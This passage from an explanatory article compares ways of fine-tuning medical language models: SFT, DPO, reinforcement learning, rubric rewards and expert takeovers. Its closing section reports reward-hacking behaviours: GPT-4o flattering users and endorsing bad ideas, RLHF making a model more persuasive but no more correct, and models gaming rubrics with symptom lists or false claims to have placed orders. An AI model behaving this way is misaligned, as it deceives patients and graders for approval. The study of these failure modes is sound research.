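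| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% | Exam key | A random wrong option |
| Summarise a hospital stay (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary |
| Choose who should reply to a patient (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 | A physician's label | The other label |
| Recognise an urgent message (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 | A physician's label | The other label |

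(For Mistral's choice of who should reply, the paper gives the score after SFT as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results.)

SFT was enough for recognising urinary infections, where the simple rule was to look for white blood cells in the urine together with symptoms. Only 300 training examples brought both models close to a perfect score. DPO produced a further significant gain on exam questions, summaries and the choice of who should reply. It also did so on urgency for Llama, but not for Mistral.

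An earlier version of the study, Savage, Ma and colleagues' *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a task that the journal article leaves out. The models had to identify the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values. Llama and Mistral both scored 0.18 before training. After SFT, Llama still scored 0.18 and Mistral scored 0.16. After DPO, Llama scored 0.27 and Mistral 0.16. Neither method significantly improved how well these small models interpreted the laboratory values.

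SFT improved exam accuracy in both models, so it doesn't generally harm medical models. But the demonstrations used here lacked the features that make transcripts risky. An exam question contains the information needed to answer it, and the message labels came from a physician who applied written criteria. The models also had much room to improve, since Llama answered 7% of the exam questions correctly before SFT.

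Although the study used DPO, it provides limited evidence about preferences because no expert chose between two drafts. For the tasks with two labels, the rejected answer was the other label and contained no new medical knowledge. Yet DPO raised Llama's score for choosing who should reply from 0.58 to 0.74. The improvement must have come from how the training used the labels.

Savage and colleagues propose that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while contrasting right and wrong answers teaches subtler patterns. They didn't test this against a second round of SFT, although they had chosen the length of training by finding where the error levelled off. A clinic that already has labels may get more out of them with DPO without using more of its doctors' time, but DPO needs two to four times as much computing power. The summary scores are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both wrote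 the preferred summaries and graded the results.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Savage and colleagues measured performance only on the tasks they trained for. Studies that tested other abilities after SFT have found losses of very different sizes. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), medical training lowered the average on general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points across its fine-tuned models.

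Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, the work behind Lambert's account of on-policy data, explain why reinforcement learning usually does less damage. They measure how far training has moved a model by the KL divergence between the new model π and the old one π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Suppose an assistant answers a question with a full, correct reply 30% of the time, a short, correct one 10% of the time, and a wrong one 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can remove the wrong replies and keep the other two in their original ratio, so that they make up 75% and 25% of answers. The divergence from the starting model is then log 2.5 = 0.92. If a clinic's transcripts contain only the short reply, SFT pushes the model towards giving it every time, and the divergence approaches log 10 = 2.30. Both models are always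 correct, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one.

The idea was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, which learned mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. Across many training settings, the model kept more of its earlier abilities with reinforcement learning than with SFT at the same level of new skill. In a smaller experiment, an image classifier was shown a digit and got credit for naming any digit that was even or odd to match. The distance from the original model, measured with π and π₀ exchanged, predicted 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% for the language models.

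The small experiment also showed that SFT can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This happened when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing behavior. The result suggests that forgetting depends heavily on which correct answers the training data contains, which a clinic can partly control.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in larger assistants. In each cell below, the first number is the gain on the new task in percentage points. The second is the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests, so a negative number means a slight improvement.

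| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model and were all correct, so errors in the data can't explain the losses. SFT on answers the model wrote before training still caused a lot of forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. This method takes much less compute than full reinforcement learning, but someone still has to check each new batch.

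Chen and colleagues found that the explanation based on distance didn't always hold in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's.

### Gentler training and rewritten answers

In a reply to this work, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting came from poorly chosen training settings. They used two settings to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on software tool use. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored about 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9 points more of its earlier abilities. They also repeated the worst case from Chen and colleagues, in which Llama learned general knowledge, and found an SFT setting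 that matched reinforcement learning with almost no forgetting.

They then chose settings for both learning and retention and compared SFT with self-distillation, which trains the model on its own outputs with guidance from a copy that has seen the demonstration. The two methods were close on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation.

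Careful tuning therefore explains much of the difference between the methods, but training on the model's own text still helped on the one professional exam. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found reinforcement learning ahead, so tuning may not eliminate the difference for every model. Joshi and colleagues didn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT across all their tasks.

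Most of the forgetting they observed affected tasks that require a model to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or refusals of harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests were more stable. A clinic that checks its tuned assistant only with a multiple-choice exam could therefore miss most of the damage.

Another remedy is to change the expert's answers before training. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) tested this in *Finetuning with Sampling*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 19,704 medical questions with supplied answers. In one version, the model rewrote each answer in its own words. In another, it repeatedly regenerated parts of the answer while shown the supplied one, and the method favoured versions the model would have been more likely to write without seeing it.

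| Training | Medical accuracy | Average of five earlier abilities | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 59.7% | 91.8% |
| SFT on the supplied answers | 44.8% | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| SFT on answers rewritten once | 45.7% | 51.2% | 82.1% |
| SFT on repeatedly regenerated answers | 45.8% | 51.6% | 83.3% |
| Self-distillation | 46.6% | 50.1% | 74.2% |

Ordinary SFT made the assistant better at medicine but removed most of its ability to do school arithmetic. A single rewrite prevented about two thirds of the average loss without reducing the medical gain, and the more elaborate method added almost nothing in this case. However, every alternative did worse than ordinary SFT on MMLU, the broad academic test, scoring 52.3% to 57.1% against 61.4%.

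Rewriting an answer in the model's own words doesn't give the model the information behind it. A claim like "Your labs are fine" is just as unsupported after the rewrite, and the model may learn it more easily. Gentle training also can't preserve a habit, such as giving safety-net advice, that the transcripts lack.

### Training against rubrics

A rubric lets experts reward safety-net advice without writing it out for every patient. Reinforcement learning against rubrics has produced large gains on medical tests. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports that a small Qwen assistant went from 7.0 to 27.2 on the hardest part of HealthBench after training on about 2,000 examples. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained with rubrics scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall grade from a language model. Both papers used language models to write the rubrics.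 They also tested the trained models against rubrics, so some of the gains may come from learning to satisfy this kind of grader.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) suggests how much a model can gain just from knowing the criteria. A large model compared medical answers with a rubric and listed the changes needed, and a smaller model made them without any training. Scores rose from 58.9% to 74.1% with the reference rubric, but only from 59.0% to 64.4% when the large model relied on its own critique. The reference rubric contained guidance that the model lacked. However, it served as an upper bound in the experiment, a bit like showing a student the marking scheme, so the difference exaggerates the improvement in medical quality.

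Experts still need to check rubrics written by a model, and they do this in different ways. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, clinicians from two fields checked these rubrics. Spine clinicians rewrote criteria they considered wrong for the patient, while clinicians who treated obesity mostly left the wording alone and marked whether the answer met each criterion.

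The clinicians also added 30 criteria, and the model's answer already satisfied 25 of them, so the original rubrics had failed to credit things the model was doing right. Content that earns no points can disappear during training, especially if the grader penalises length. An omission from a rubric could therefore remove a good habit, much as an omission from a transcript does.

### Corrections that start from the model's own work

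Experts can also take over a task that the model has begun. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that repair software, a job that can take 80 turns. The student, the model being trained, started each task. At a random point in the first 30 turns, an expert that could see everything the student had done took over and finished the work. The expert was another model, not a person, and for the 32-billion-parameter student it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

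Lauffer and colleagues kept only attempts that passed the software's tests and in which no model had repeated itself, then trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student had already learned from 2,000 complete expert attempts.

| Further training of the 32B student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete attempts | 39.0% |
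| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete attempts | 40.0% |
| Takeovers included, but training also on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Takeovers included, but without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

The mixture with 1,922 examples did better than 3,000 complete attempts, probably because complete attempts rarely show how to recover from a student's mistakes. In one printed example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it.

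Training on attempts that the student had completed alone made the 32B model much worse, even though all the attempts had passed the tests. The 7B model gained little or nothing from the same approach. Training on the student's turns in the takeovers also cancelled nearly all of the takeovers' benefit at 32B. Some problems were easy enough for a student to solve despite repeating unproductive steps, so passing the tests didn't guarantee that the steps were worth copying. On-policy data can therefore be harmful if it is selected only by the final result. The same problem could arise in medicine, where a patient might recover despite a poor conversation.

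A clinic could imitate the method by letting a nurse take over a chat when the assistant misses something. The nurse would have to work only from information available to the assistant. The nurse's messages would show the model how to recover, and writing them would take far less work than the step-by-step feedback that NAIL needs. Lauffer and colleagues suggest extending the method to human experts but didn't test it.

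### How judges lead a model astray

Preference training has fixed some of the problems caused by fine-tuning on transcripts, including missing safety-net advice and invented comparisons with earlier scans, but it has also caused new ones. It often makes answers too long, because a longer answer gives a judge more to approve of. In *FLAME*, DPO on pairs graded for helpfulness added more false facts to biographies than true ones.

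Flattery can win approval too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Patients' ratings could have the same effect on a medical assistant. A patient who wanted antibiotics may well give a thumbs-down to a correct explanation of why they won't help.

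Judges can also reward an answer for sounding right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but more persuasive. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming. They weren't experts with unlimited time, but expert judges can be rushed too, such as a doctor who has half a minute for each message.

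A model gains less from flattery when it is graded with a rubric, but it can still exploit the rubric. If the rubric for the cough message gives five points for naming the signs that need same-day care, a model can earn those points by listing thirty symptoms, and the patient won't know which ones matter. A criterion for arranging the right test would reward the sentence "I have placed an order for this", even if the model can't place orders. Deducting points for excessive length or false claims helps, provided the grader can recognise them.

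None of these methods removes an error that the experts share. Doctors choosing between drafts may notice an omission they would have made themselves, but they are less likely to reject a drug that they would have prescribed. Preference training can then make the error more common than it was among the doctors. In the theory behind DPO, the trained model is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

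where r is the reward that best explains the experts' choices. Suppose that 60% of doctors prefer a draft with an outdated drug and 40% prefer the current one. The difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4). If the reference model gave the two drafts equal probability, the trained model prescribes the outdated drug 69% of the time at β = 0.5, 79% at 0.3 and 98% at 0.1, the three values that Savage and colleagues tried. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature of a model that had copied the 60 to 40 split, except that training now builds it into the model.

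A shared error is easier to find in a rubric than in thousands of replies or choices. A criterion that awards points for a particular antibiotic is a single line, and a second doctor can check it against the current guideline before training begins. If nobody does, reinforcement learning will reward that antibiotic every time the criterion applies.
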